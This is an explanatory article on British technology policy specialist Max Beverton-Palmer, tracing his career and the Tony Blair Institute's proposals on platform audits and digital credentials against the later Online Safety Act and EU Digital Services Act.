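# Max Beverton-Palmer: career and work in UK technology and internet policy

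## Career: Ofcom, Sky, the Tony Blair Institute and Nvidia

Max Beverton-Palmer is a British technology policy specialist. His latest documented post is Head of Public Policy for the UK at Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips that run large AI models. Before that he worked at the communications regulator Ofcom, the broadcaster Sky and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a policy institute that the former prime minister founded. He led TBI's work on internet policy and is best known for three ideas from those years: independent audits of online platforms, digital credentials as an alternative to banning anonymity, and an alliance of countries to keep the internet open.

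The fullest outline of his career is *Max Beverton-Palmer*, an undated profile on the website of the Centre for Science and Policy, a University of Cambridge centre that brings policy professionals together with academics. The profile begins with Ofcom and omits his education and the dates of his jobs. Papers and listings that mention his title at the time help date his work at the Tony Blair Institute. For Ofcom and Sky, the sources give only the order in which he held the posts.

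### Ofcom and Sky

At Ofcom he worked on broadcast regulation, net neutrality, broadband infrastructure and spectrum. Ofcom licenses television and radio channels, holds them to a code on matters such as harm, accuracy and impartiality, and can fine those that break it. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms, without blocking or slowing a rival's service. Work on broadband infrastructure concerns the cables and exchanges, particularly the terms on which a network's owner must let competitors use it. Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies that mobile phones, television and other wireless services share, and Ofcom decides who may use which part.

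Ofcom was not yet responsible for online safety in the present sense. Television channels answered to it for what they showed, but social networks carrying the same clips did not. Sky, his next employer, strongly emphasized that difference.

As Head of Digital Policy at Sky, Beverton-Palmer led the company's UK and EU policy work on online advertising, internet safety and online regulation. He also worked with its technology and product teams on the ethics of design. Sky is an internet provider as well as a broadcaster, and by 2018 it was campaigning for new rules on the large platforms. That July it published *Keeping consumers safe online*, a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Communications Chambers. Mark Bunting, a former Ofcom regulator, wrote the report. According to its summary, platforms were already regulating speech through their terms of use and the algorithms that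 rank and recommend posts, but outsiders had no systematic way to assess the results. European law made platforms liable only where they had "actual knowledge" of illegal content.

Bunting proposed a statutory framework with a code of practice, a list of the companies it covered, incentives and sanctions, and an independent oversight body. Platforms would continue to write their own policies, moderate content and hear appeals. Those above a minimum size would have to notify the oversight body, help fund it, and supply information or assess a harm when the body made a specific, evidence-based request. Smaller platforms would have lighter duties or none, and illegal and seriously harmful content would take priority over merely unpleasant material. The industry could run the body, much as the Advertising Standards Authority oversees advertising, with a regulator ready to step in if needed. If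 the companies failed to set one up within a reasonable time, the state should provide it, perhaps through Ofcom.

Five days later, Adam Kinsley, Sky's director of policy, gave Sky's reasons for wanting this to the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications, for its inquiry *The Internet* (2018). Kinsley argued first that consumers had no protection when they used platforms outside the traditional regulatory system. The platforms' private rules did not even amount to self-regulation like the ASA's, Kinsley said, because the ASA is independent and a court can review its decisions. Kinsley also contrasted companies like Sky, which operate within a British regulatory framework and turn up when ministers call them in, with global platforms that may have designed their products without thinking of the most vulnerable users.

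Sky also had a commercial interest in its campaign, because it owns the rights to many programmes and copies of them appear on other companies' services. Kinsley praised YouTube's Content ID, a tool that uses data from the rights holder to take down a copy and stop it from reappearing, and wanted European copyright law to require platforms without a similar tool to do the same. Iain Wood of TalkTalk, another internet provider, advised the committee to treat copyright separately from harmful content. That seems right. Sky's commercial interest is a reason to read its campaign with some care, but it has little to do with whether a platform's handling of, say, a child's complaint needs outside scrutiny.

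Daniel Butler of Virgin Media raised the more serious disagreement. He thought existing law already left room for a great deal of useful voluntary action, and that a new regulator, which he did not oppose, would be only a partial answer. He also warned against the German model, in which platforms faced fines if they failed to remove certain content quickly. Such fines give companies a strong incentive to delete anything doubtful, including lawful speech. Kinsley replied that platforms were already deleting on a vast scale without accountability, with Twitter removing about a million accounts a day. That reply works for a scheme that inspects how platforms make their decisions, but less well if platforms end up being penalised over individual posts, because they would again have an incentive to delete lawful speech.

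Kinsley also complained about voluntary codes. He had sat through working groups in Brussels that spent ages drafting a code, after which a commissioner held up the document and nobody checked what companies did next. He wanted the new body to measure and report on progress. Beverton-Palmer later proposed platform audits, which address the same weakness. However, public accounts of the 2018 campaign credit Bunting with the report and Kinsley with the testimony, and Beverton-Palmer's part in either is unknown. The subject fell within his job, if he was already in it that summer.

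### The online harms debate

"Online harms" is the UK policy term for illegal or damaging content and behaviour online. In 2019 the government published a White Paper, a formal statement of its plans for legislation, proposing a duty of care that would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to protect their users from harm. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, later told a parliamentary committee that the duty came out of her research with the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation, and that she thought this work had inspired the White Paper. A draft bill followed in 2021. That September the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill (2021), with members from both Houses, took evidence from witnesses including the Epilepsy Society and Mencap, in *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill*. By May 2022 a Commons committee was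 examining the bill itself. In a session recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Public Bill Committees debates in the Commons* (2022), the MP Alex Davies-Jones raised a common criticism, that most of the detail would arrive only in secondary legislation after the bill became law. This left MPs struggling to define "legal but harmful" content, which breaks no law but may still hurt people. William Perrin of Carnegie answered that he had foreseen the problem. He had worked on an earlier private member's bill, which did not pass, that would have made Ofcom report on the range of risks to fill the gaps. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and Ofcom's *The implementation of the online safety act* (2025) sets out the regulator's responsibility for implementing and enforcing it.

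### The Tony Blair Institute

Beverton-Palmer's documented years at TBI fall between the White Paper and the Act, when the main choices were still open. The earliest record of him there is a paper from November 2019. He was Head of Internet Policy in October 2020 and Director of the Internet Policy Unit by September 2021. *Open internet under threat*, an article from the media trade association FIPP, quotes him as director on the Institute's plan for governing the global internet. He still had that title on 1 July 2022, when the podcast Synthetic Society (2022) released Tom Ascott's interview with him about the open internet and how technology companies should deal with hostile governments. The date he left is not public.

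Besides online harms, his brief covered digital government, the global governance of technology, and what the Cambridge profile lists as "democracy tech and participation", roughly the use of digital tools to involve people in politics.

He did much of this work with others, including Chris Yiu and Andrew Bennett at the Institute. Yiu was already there when Beverton-Palmer's name first appeared in connection with it. *Future Thinking*, an Internet Society interview from January 2019, introduces Yiu as senior policy fellow for technology in a TBI team called Renewing the Centre. Two other collaborators, Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney, worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The two institutes worked together on a paper about defending the open internet, which the Tony Blair Institute published in the week of the June 2021 G7 summit in Cornwall.

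While he was Head of Internet Policy, he also held a policy fellowship at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, which consisted mainly of meetings with academics. "We are consciously political in our policy work," he wrote in his statement of objectives for the centre, and he saw his role as turning academic thinking into something politicians could act on. He wanted recommendations to be "radical (but implementable)" and hoped to test the radical ones on the other fellows and the academics. He also wanted help from the university's researchers because TBI's internet team was small and could not match their depth. He had drawn up questions for them from his work programme for the coming year, and he most wanted help with digital government, geopolitics and technological innovation.

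People who want a fellowship tend to promise collaboration, so the statement calls for some caution. He acknowledged that the call for multi-disciplinary policymaking "has become a truism" before saying that he meant to practise it. Still, the statement is a fair guide to reading the TBI papers, which are proposals for governments to adopt and were meant from the beginning to be politically useful. For that reason, it is useful to ask how much research supports each one, and whether the parts that appeal to a minister are also the parts that would make it work.

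The fellowship probably began by spring 2021. The centre's page on him lists its online lecture that March by Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, and its annual meeting in London that October. The page now lists him as a Continuing Policy Fellow.

### Nvidia

He joined Nvidia at some point after July 2022. The source for the post is the Cambridge profile, which is undated, so it doesn't show when he started or whether he is still there. No known speech, piece of parliamentary evidence or official meeting names him as Nvidia's representative. A conference programme from 2025 or later by techUK, the trade association for the IT industry, lists Nvidia's head of public policy on a panel about the UK's strategic advantages in AI, but it is unconfirmed whether the speaker was Beverton-Palmer.

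The job, if he still held it, became much more prominent in 2025. On 9 June Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told London Tech Week that Britain had the largest AI ecosystem in the world without its own infrastructure, as Sifted's *Nvidia’s chief says UK is missing AI infrastructure* (2025) reported, while the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced £1 billion for computing power. Nvidia set up a UK Sovereign AI Industry Forum of leading British businesses, which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, welcomed in NVIDIA's *‘AI Maker, Not an AI Taker’*. The same post cites an analysis by the consultancy Public First that found stronger economic growth in regions with more data centres, though data centres may go where growth is already strong. In September, around President Trump's state visit, Nvidia and its partners promised 120,000 of its Blackwell chips for the UK, with up to 60,000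 running by 2026, according to NVIDIA's *The UK’s ‘Goldilocks Moment for AI’*. City AM's *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal* put the value at £11 billion. The sites it described included a supercomputer with 24,000 chips that Microsoft and the data-centre company Nscale planned for Loughton in Essex. Nvidia committed a separate £2 billion to British AI start-ups, as Connected Places' *Accelerating AI-Readiness* (2025) notes in its account of a House of Lords roundtable. By mid-2026 Nvidia was reporting progress, though much of it was still planned. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* counts twice as many AI cloud providers "planning to deploy" in the UK as a year earlier. One of them, Nebius, expected its three new installations to reach 65 megawatts in 2027, and BT and Nscale had announced data centres at three existing BT sites. These claims come from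 Nvidia, its partners and ministers, and Beverton-Palmer has made no known public statement on any of them.

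## Regulating online platforms by auditing them

Large social media companies publish transparency reports, their own accounts of how they moderate content. In 2020 TBI proposed that independent auditors check these reports every year, much as accountants check a company's books, and that Ofcom supervise the auditors. Beverton-Palmer worked at TBI at the time, but no known source names the proposal's author.

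The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) first raised the idea in *What next for online harms and regulation?*, a commentary published on 29 November 2019. It ends with topics for the months ahead, including the question of what online regulation could learn from financial services and audit, and lists Beverton-Palmer as the contact for readers' responses. TBI promised an analysis of the audit industry in February 2020 and published one in two parts on 30 July. None of these documents has a byline. Internet policy was Beverton-Palmer's brief, so he probably contributed to the audit papers, but how much of them he wrote is unknown.

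### The 2019 principles

TBI set out six principles for regulating online harms. It first argued for a regulator established by law, because the companies alone wrote the rules for services that people used more deeply than any earlier medium. TBI thought codes of conduct were useful, but argued that a company whose commercial interests conflict with the public's has little reason to hold itself to them. It said a regulator should set the outcomes it wants and assess the processes that platforms use to reach them, because new products would soon make detailed rules out of date.

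TBI also wanted regulators to consider more than the removal of content. In its view, illegal material such as images of child sexual abuse should be removed everywhere without delay, and technology companies already shared a tool, PhotoDNA, that identifies such images as users upload them. TBI shared Daniel Butler's worry that pressure to remove other harmful content quickly leads companies to delete too much. It thought this pressure might also lead companies to avoid looking for such content, so that nobody could blame them for what they found. Amplification, the ranking and recommending of posts, could matter more than hosting, because it can determine whether a harmful post stays isolated or reaches a mass audience.

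Another principle put victims at the centre of policy. TBI gave the example of users harassing trans people, coordinating through the same tools that help others connect. It favoured using a digital "time-out" before abuse turned into threats. It took a similar approach to grey-area content, which may be harmless in a single post but damaging in large amounts. TBI suggested that depressive black-and-white memes on Instagram could lead a vulnerable person toward material that encourages suicide. Deleting the memes would interfere with lawful expression and might remove a sign that someone needs help. A platform could instead avoid recommending them.

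TBI objected to people using "algorithm" as shorthand for technology they did not understand. It divided algorithmic systems into inputs (data and the knowledge designers build in), decision-making (the models and rules) and outcomes (the posts and adverts people see). Someone without a computer science degree can ask sensible questions about each part.

The final principle was that regulation can protect free speech. TBI cited the First Amendment to the US Constitution as an example. It is an awkward one, because the amendment forbids Congress to restrict speech, which supports limiting a regulator better than it supports creating one. TBI's more practical safeguard was to have the regulator judge a platform's procedures rather than individual lawful posts. The regulator would need access to those procedures, many of which are confidential.

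### The February 2020 response

The Tony Blair Institute addressed this problem in *Online harms: Our View on the UK Government Plans* (2020), its response to the government's latest proposals. The institute supported the duty of care and thought Ofcom suited to the job "for now", but worried that Ofcom might become a single point of failure across too many industries. It also opposed any power for ministers to direct Ofcom's work on content, as they could already set priorities for its work on telecoms.

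TBI's main criticism was that the plans needed stronger powers of investigation. It wanted Ofcom to define and measure "platform health", its term for good outcomes such as healthy communities and debates. Ofcom would check whether a platform had measures to prevent harm, whether it followed them, whether they worked, and how healthy the platform was as a result. It would judge health partly from the platform's own figures and partly from independent investigation or audit. TBI suggested placing a tier of independent experts between Ofcom and the platforms. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had just made a similar recommendation, that a regulator be able to give independent experts secure access to platform data for audits.

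TBI also thought a close relationship between regulator and platform, with scrutiny on the regulator's terms, might improve safety more in the long run than large fines or criminal liability for directors. Whether it would depends heavily on how much the regulator can find out.

### What an auditor would look for

Outsiders know only what a platform publishes about how it trains the software that classifies posts. The Tony Blair Institute's *Online Harms: Bring in the Auditors* (2020) called this an information asymmetry and argued that transparency reports could not remove it, because the companies decide what goes into them. A regulator with strong powers but poor information would either make bad decisions or be too cautious to make any.

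An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 hateful posts in a month and correctly reports that it found 950 of them, or 95%, before any user complained. If another 4,000 hateful posts stayed up, the platform removed only 20% of the total. The 95% describes only the posts it removed, and that rate can rise as the service gets worse. If the platform hid its complaints button and the 50 posts that users would have reported stayed up, it would remove only the 950 posts it found itself and report a rate of 100%.

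An auditor could not calculate the 20% removal rate from the log of removed posts, because the log leaves out the 4,000 hateful posts still on the service. The auditor would need a random sample of everything on the service, including posts that nobody flagged, and independent reviewers to judge them. The sample would have to be large. If the platform carries 10 million posts, a random 10,000 would contain about four of the hateful ones. At 95% confidence, finding four is consistent with between about 1,100 and 10,200 hateful posts still on the service, and so with a removal rate between 9% and 48%. The auditor could narrow that range by sampling more heavily among posts that the platform's software rates as suspicious, then correcting for the oversampling, but this requires access to the software's scores.

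An auditor would also need the times of complaints to check whether the platform found the 950 posts first, and its definition of "hateful" to check whether it had narrowed the category to improve its figures. Viewing data would show how many people saw the missed posts, which matters because 4,000 unseen posts may do less harm than one the platform recommended to a million people.

The Tony Blair Institute described the method it had in mind in a companion note, *Applying the Principles of Audit to Online Harms Regulation* (2020). Financial auditors first assess where a company's statements might be wrong, then gather evidence on those risks and report an opinion to shareholders. They test internal controls, talk to directors and staff, check what the company gives them, and look for what might be missing.

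TBI cited the electronics company Philips, which publishes environmental and social data alongside its accounts, as a precedent for auditing something other than money. In 2008 the accountancy firm KPMG gave "limited assurance" on the non-financial part, and by 2011 the data had reached "reasonable assurance", which requires more thorough checks. The comparison is limited because people disagree more about whether a post is hateful than about how much electricity a factory used. TBI wanted auditors to examine procedures as well as results, partly so that regulators would not have to rule on each kind of harm. But the invented platform might follow sensible procedures exactly and still miss 4,000 posts, so auditing procedures alone would not be enough.

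### Four ways to check a platform

In the July paper, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) compared audit with three alternatives. One was an inspectorate like Ofsted, which inspects schools in England. It would provide close scrutiny and public reports, but TBI thought it would take up a lot of everyone's resources and threaten free expression by intervening too much. The companion note added that inspections are more binary than audits, giving the example of how many fire extinguishers a school needs. That description leaves out part of Ofsted's work, because its inspectors also judge the quality of teaching.

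Another option was to extend the information powers that Ofcom already had over telecoms companies under the Communications Act 2003. These powers were well established and enforceable, but they suit specific investigations better than ongoing scrutiny. They also require the regulator to know what to ask, and speculative requests can create a lot of work for companies.

Platforms could assess and report on themselves, guided by codes of practice. This would be the cheapest option and would protect their independence, but nobody outside the company would verify the results, and the regulator could do little if a platform broke its terms.

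TBI preferred audits because they would give the regulator and the public continuous assurance, build on the reports that companies already published and follow a practice that worked in other industries. The only drawback it listed was potential conflicts of interest. This comparison is rather generous to audits because it omits the cost to companies, even though TBI wanted every company under the new regime to submit an audit each year and had warned in February against standards that only the largest platforms could meet. An annual audit is also not obviously more continuous than an annual inspection.

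TBI recommended that the law require annual independent audits of platforms' transparency reports, covering the procedures that affect users' safety. It also recommended giving Ofcom powers over the auditors like those John Kingman had proposed for financial audit. Kingman's 2018 review responded to criticism that the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees auditors, was too close to the industry, and called for a new statutory regulator accountable to Parliament. On that model, Ofcom would set audit standards, register auditors, monitor the audit market and be able to impose sanctions after a bad audit. It would also keep its own powers to investigate and gather information.

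### Whether auditors can be independent

The Tony Blair Institute acknowledged that a firm that wants to keep a client has a reason not to upset it. It noted that financial auditors have to reconcile the priorities of their clients' managers with their own interests and their duties. It suggested that the "big four" accountancy firms might have the resources to audit platforms, but said more work was needed on conflicts of interest and on ensuring enough variety among auditors.

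TBI replied that audit helps maintain confidence in financial reporting despite these flaws, and that a regulator could contain them. Ofcom would monitor audit prices and check whether firms were subsidising cheap audits with other work for the same clients. That would help against the most obvious abuses, but TBI did not specify who would choose the auditor. If the platform did, a strict auditor would still risk losing the platform's business, even with Ofcom monitoring the market. Having Ofcom choose the auditor would address this problem more directly.

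There was some evidence that an auditor can criticise the company that hired it. Facebook had commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a civil liberties leader, who worked with a law firm. Facebook assigned three full-time managers and more than 15 other staff to support the audit. It still concluded that the company had devoted too few resources to civil rights and moved too slowly. But the audit was voluntary, and no regulator could penalise Facebook for the result.

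Voluntary reviews also depend on which companies come forward. The Internet Commission, a non-profit founded in 2018, evaluates how online services moderate content, and TBI named it as a possible auditor. Beverton-Palmer appears in the listing for one of the commission's roundtables. The well-known participants in its first review (Internet Commission, 2021) were the BBC, the dating services Tinder and Meetic, the children's app Popjam and Sony's PlayStation. They did not include any of the largest social networks.

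Others also wanted compulsory or at least regular audits. First Draft, an organisation that worked on misinformation, argued in *We need independent platform oversight in 2021* that auditors should decide what data they need. *Making Audits Meaningful*, a white paper on AI in content moderation, proposes legally required audits governed by the principles of independence, access, publicity and resources.

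### Annual audits in the EU

The Tony Blair Institute returned to the idea in *Social Media Futures* in October 2021, after the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal Facebook research. *Social Media Futures* argued that leaks depend on individuals, transparency reports are selective, and official investigations begin only once a problem is public. It called for annual audits of large technology firms with "significant geopolitical influence", at the firms' own expense. This was narrower than the 2020 plan and would spare small platforms the cost. It cited Article 28 of the EU's draft Digital Services Act as a practical example.

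The leaked papers also showed that Facebook had software to detect hate speech and misinformation in the United States and other priority countries, but lacked similar measures in Ethiopia, even during a civil conflict. Audits in rich countries might miss this problem. TBI had already called for international audit standards in 2020.

The EU's audit rule became Article 37 of the final Act. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. It is also more specific than TBI was about conflicts of interest. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the company still chooses the auditor. The European Commission published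 its draft five months after TBI's paper, and no known source connects the two.

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. The big four did much of the work, as TBI had thought they might, and EY audited both Google and Meta. The Commission has not had to wait for audits to enforce the rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, in a case it had opened two years earlier, before the first audit reports. It is harder to tell whether the audits have made platforms safer, because they assess compliance with legal duties. A platform can comply with a duty to have a complaints system, for example, while missing most of the hateful posts that nobody complains about.

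### Optional audits in the UK

Britain's Online Safety Act relies mainly on platforms' own reports and on Ofcom's powers to demand information, both of which TBI had thought weaker than audit. The Act also lets Ofcom obtain a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom Ofcom appoints or approves. The platform pays for the report, but Ofcom controls who writes it, which is a better protection than anything in TBI's paper. The main difference from TBI's plan is that Ofcom decides whether an audit takes place.

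Ofcom's *Transparency Reporting* explains that only "categorised services", which are listed on a public register, must publish transparency reports. Ofcom tells each one what to publish, so companies can no longer choose only the figures that suit them. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom also uses these reports to produce its own. However, the Act does not require an independent auditor to check the companies' reports every year.

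This system has been slow to start. Ofcom expected to begin issuing notices in 2025, according to its *Nowhere to hide for tech firms on online safety* (2024). The rules on which services count as categorised then faced a legal challenge, and Ofcom did not publish the register until 10 July 2026, according to Littlewood and Miah's *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services* (2026). In late November Ofcom was still consulting on the notices. The law firm Mishcon de Reya gives summer 2027 as the deadline for the first reports, seven years after TBI's paper.

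Ofcom has already used its information powers to find weaknesses in how platforms assess their own risks. It reviewed 104 risk assessments, and 69 did not name the person responsible, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*. Many providers had too little evidence for their risk ratings, particularly for low ones, and struggled to explain how they knew their safety measures worked. An auditor would test these kinds of claims about risks and safety measures.

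In May 2026 Ofcom came closer to ordering such tests. TikTok and YouTube had told it that their feeds were already safe for children, but in a survey published by Ofcom (2026), 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds had come across harmful content within four weeks. Of the secondary-school children who saw such content, 53% remembered seeing some on TikTok. Surveys can pick up harm that nobody reports to the platform, but they depend on memory and cannot show why the software recommended a post. To verify the companies' claims, Ofcom said it was "exploring" independent audits by a skilled expert and remote inspections, in which it would watch moderation systems, algorithms and age checks working in real time.

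Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* describes this as a willingness to use more of the regulator's enforcement tools. But in late June, Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) still referred only to the "potential use" of these powers. On 16 July, Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok. Its *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) describes a first stage of gathering evidence with Ofcom's formal powers, but does not announce an audit.

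Ofcom also still uses companies' own reports. In October X submitted the first of its quarterly reports on what it does when users report suspected hate and terror content, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). Such a report can show how X handles complaints, but it would not reveal posts like the invented platform's 4,000 if nobody had complained about them.

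TBI had doubted that any regulator could hire enough technically skilled people to scrutinise these companies alone. In October 2026 Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*The work of Ofcom*, 2026) that Ofcom had added 450 people for online safety, but had spent a year and a half writing codes and would need more resources. That week two Ofcom lawyers were in court against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. So Ofcom did hire in large numbers, but TBI's worry about an unequal contest was reasonable.

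Some of the people who shaped the Act think the regulator is too cautious. Jeremy Wright, who was culture secretary when the government produced the White Paper, told the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) inquiry in November that the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Lorna Woods said that Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks. If that is right, Ofcom may make little use of a power to order audits unless the law requires them.

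The same witnesses heard a dispute over whether platforms must proactively scan for illegal content, which would affect what an auditor could criticise. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft bill, thought the Act's duty to prevent access to such content required scanning, but said Ofcom had denied this. On Ofcom's reading, a platform that missed thousands of illegal posts might not breach that duty if nobody had reported them.

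The Children's Media Foundation has proposed that Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, use their existing powers to run a mandatory annual audit of services that children use. The foundation thinks this would need a direction from the Secretary of State and a clear government mandate, but no new Act of Parliament.

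## Online anonymity, digital identity and public services

In March 2021 the Tony Blair Institute published a paper opposing a ban on anonymous social media accounts. It proposed digital credentials instead, which would let users prove one fact about themselves, such as being over 13, and keep the rest private. Beverton-Palmer's link to this paper is stronger than his link to the audit proposal. The institute listed him and his colleague Andrew Bennett as the paper's contacts, and a government-commissioned study, Revealing Reality's *Abuse and anonymity* (2022), credits the paper to both men.

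### The calls for a ban

The paper followed a wave of racist abuse on social media. The footballers Reece James and Harry Maguire, the former cricketer Kevin Pietersen, the Football Association and several MPs had questioned whether anonymity made such abuse easier. Katie Price, a television personality, had started a petition that passed 100,000 signatures, enough for Parliament to consider a debate.

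TBI argued for keeping anonymity on the usual grounds that it protects people who expose corruption or repression and lets members of stigmatised groups find support without revealing who they are. It also gave a lighter reason, that many people keep a second account to join a new community or try out a different side of themselves without their employer or family following them there.

TBI accepted that anonymity had made people feel they could abuse others without consequences, but pointed out that Facebook still had plenty of abuse despite its real-names policy. This is good evidence that such a policy does not end abuse, but weaker evidence that compulsory identification would fail to reduce it. TBI did not compare abuse rates. It also complained in the same paper that social networks verified almost nobody except high-profile users, and a real-names rule is much easier to evade when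 users don't have to prove their names.

### Proving one fact at a time

A passport or driving licence contains far more information than most checks require. Someone who shows one to buy alcohol reveals their full date of birth, and perhaps their home address, when the shop only needs to know that they are over 18. TBI wanted to split this information into separate credentials, stored in a secure app that only the user controls.

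In a typical system of this kind, an organisation that has already checked the user's documents issues a digitally signed statement, such as "over 18". The user's app sends the statement to a website, which checks the signature to confirm that the statement is genuine. The website receives the user's age group but not their name.

TBI suggested that social networks use such credentials to create several tiers of verified account, an idea it took from the identity specialist Dave Birch. Users might prove only that they were real people, or they might prove more. They could then choose which tiers appeared in their timelines. Twitter already let users hide accounts without a photo or a confirmed email address, but TBI thought these tools were hard to find and let too much abuse through.

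### One message under three systems

Suppose a man opens a throwaway account after a football match and sends a player a racist private message. Under the 2021 system, the player would read the message and then report it. The platform might close the account, but the man could open another within minutes. The police would struggle to find him because the platform never checked who he was.

With credentials, the player could accept messages only from accounts that had proved a real person was behind them. The throwaway account has no credential, so its message would not reach him. The sender would go unpunished and could still post the insult publicly, where anyone who had not turned on the filter might see it. TBI expected that being unable to reach the player would discourage the sender.

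He could also get a credential and try again. The message would then arrive, and the platform would need to make its ban last. If he could open any number of accounts with that credential, he could return as a verified person after each ban. The identity app could prevent this by giving the platform the same anonymous code whenever he signs up, so that the platform recognises him without learning his name. TBI's plan depends on solving this problem, but TBI did not discuss it.

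If the law required real names online, a man who wanted to send a player an abusive message would have to prove his identity before opening an account, which might deter him. If he sent the message anyway, the player would still read it, but the police could identify him. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) thought that prosecutions would remain difficult, particularly across borders, and that everyone with a legitimate reason for using a pseudonym would lose the ability to use one.

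In its comparison table, TBI says that credentials stop abuse before it reaches the victim. They do so only when the victim uses the filter and the abuser has no credential. The filter also blocks harmless messages. If only one in ten of the player's genuine fans had a credential, he would lose messages from the other nine and would probably turn the filter off. The plan therefore needs many people to sign up.

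### Should the police be able to unmask users?

TBI left open a trade-off between high take-up of digital identity and the ability to identify users. It thought people would adopt digital identity only if it was secure and under their own control, which could mean that nobody could identify a user even if the police had a warrant. It would also be harder to find someone who had posted about self-harm and needed help. But if platforms or the police could unmask people, fewer might join, and the filters would protect nobody. TBI leaned towards accepting the limits on the police, without evidence of how many users an unmasking power would deter.

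Later evidence suggests it may have overestimated the number. Most of Revealing Reality's interviewees who benefited from anonymity wanted to hide their identity from other users but would accept the platform knowing it. The campaign group Clean Up The Internet cited a January 2021 poll in which 81% of UK social media users said they were willing to verify their identity. However, some people who agree to a check in a survey may not complete one, and some who trust a platform with their name may not want the police to have it.

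### The case for making platforms offer verification

*Written evidence (DRG0002)*, which Clean Up The Internet sent to a House of Lords committee in November 2021, also opposed a ban. By then, a petition on Parliament's website calling for a ban had almost 700,000 signatures. The group wanted every user to have the right to verify their identity, to see whether others had done so, and to block all unverified accounts at once.

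The group differed from TBI mainly in wanting the law to require these tools. Platforms sell advertising based on how many users they have and how active those users are, so they have a reason to tolerate fake accounts. The group gave the example of Twitter's claim that 99% of the accounts that abused England players after the Euros final in July 2021 were identifiable. Twitter did not check the names or birth dates that users gave, so the group argued that an account in the name of Mickey Mouse could have counted as identifiable. An independent auditor with access to the accounts could have settled the dispute.

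The group also thought a verification check would usually need to confirm a person's name and location, while TBI's basic credential would confirm neither. But it wanted independent companies to be able to do the check and pass the platform only a token, which would work much like a credential.

Critics could object that both plans create a two-tier internet, where people who remain anonymous, some of them vulnerable, reach fewer readers. Clean Up The Internet replied that platforms' safety duties should cover everyone and that unverified users could use the filter too. This would help protect them from abuse, but if a domestic abuse survivor asked for advice anonymously, people who filter out unverified accounts would still not see the request.

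### What the 2022 study found

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) commissioned Revealing Reality in autumn 2021 to investigate whether anonymity leads to abuse. The agency reviewed earlier research and interviewed experts and 23 social media users. Nine of the users had abused others, 18 had suffered abuse and ten relied on anonymity; many belonged to more than one group.

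Several large studies in the review linked anonymity to more abuse, but they defined abuse differently and often ignored its severity. South Korea had restricted anonymity and then reversed the policy, with little evidence that it had worked. Few of the abusers interviewed said they would stop if they had to identify themselves. Some had become anonymous only after platforms banned them under their real names. Revealing Reality concluded that a ban on anonymity would harm some users without solving the problem.

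Much of the anonymous abuse that victims described came from disposable "burner" accounts. A self-described troll, whom the researchers called Fred, found it very easy to return under a new name after each suspension. This supports TBI's focus on unverified accounts, but Revealing Reality also suggested making new accounts wait before they can post, a simpler remedy that would slow Fred down without any digital identity system. The study was too small to measure how common any of this is, and the most malicious abusers were unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

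### What UK law requires

The law now includes something close to TBI's filter. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, "Category 1" services must offer all adult users the option to verify their identity. They must also offer a filter that stops unverified users from interacting with a user's posts and makes that user less likely to see posts from unverified users. Category 1 services are the larger platforms, such as Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026). These duties do not require any adult to verify their identity.

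The details are still in draft. Ofcom's *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026), a consultation that closed on 2 October, proposes that verification should be relevant to its purpose, reliable, open to all adults and clearly explained. Platforms would decide which facts to check and which parts of the service the filter covers, provided it does not materially interfere with the service's core offering. Private messages seem an obvious place for a filter, but a platform might argue that its recommended feed should be exempt.

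The Act's approach is simpler than TBI's plan. The filter separates verified users from everyone else, without letting people choose between tiers. The Act allows any method of verification, so a platform could accept a credential that reveals one fact, or ask for a passport. Clean Up The Internet got two of its three requests, but the duties Ofcom describes do not include showing everyone which users are verified.

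Age checks, by contrast, are becoming compulsory. In its *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026), Ofcom said it had told the platforms that children use most to enforce their minimum ages with highly effective checks. TBI's "over 13" credential would have suited this purpose. In June 2026 the government announced it would go further and ban under-16s from social media.

The government set out the rules for its under-16s social media ban on 7 December. From 26 May 2027, platforms must use highly effective age checks to stop under-16s from holding accounts, according to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026). The government expects the ban to cover YouTube, X, Instagram, TikTok, Discord and others, but not messaging apps. Ofcom will publish the final list in May and can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A platform can avoid the ban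 by removing the features that trigger it, such as an infinite feed, according to Self's *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (2026). The Liberal Democrat spokesperson Anna Sabine warned that children might move to smaller and potentially more harmful services.

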